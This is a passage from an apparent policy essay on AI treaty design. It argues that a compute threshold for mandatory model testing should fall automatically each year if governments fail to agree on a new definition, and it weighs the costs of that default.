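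If the treaty calls only for a review, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does every three years, the duties remain in force when a review meeting fails, but so does the old threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, after three years that threshold would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much compute at signature.

A better default would keep the duty in force and tighten the definition automatically. For instance, governments could agree to test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and set a date two years later for choosing a better definition. If they failed to agree, the threshold would fall to a third of its level each year, to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. A country that blocked the talks would then bring more of its own models under the rules. The threshold would also roughly keep pace with better algorithms without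 a vote.

Under this default, the falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies whose models were harmless, and it would reach the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to miss hidden sites. Governments with leading developers might refuse to sign, or leave before the threshold fell very far, though they would probably be less likely to do so if it triggered only reports or tests. The term would also have to be short, because five years of algorithmic progress at the rate in these proposals would make almost any initial figure meaningless, but even two years is little time for a treaty conference.
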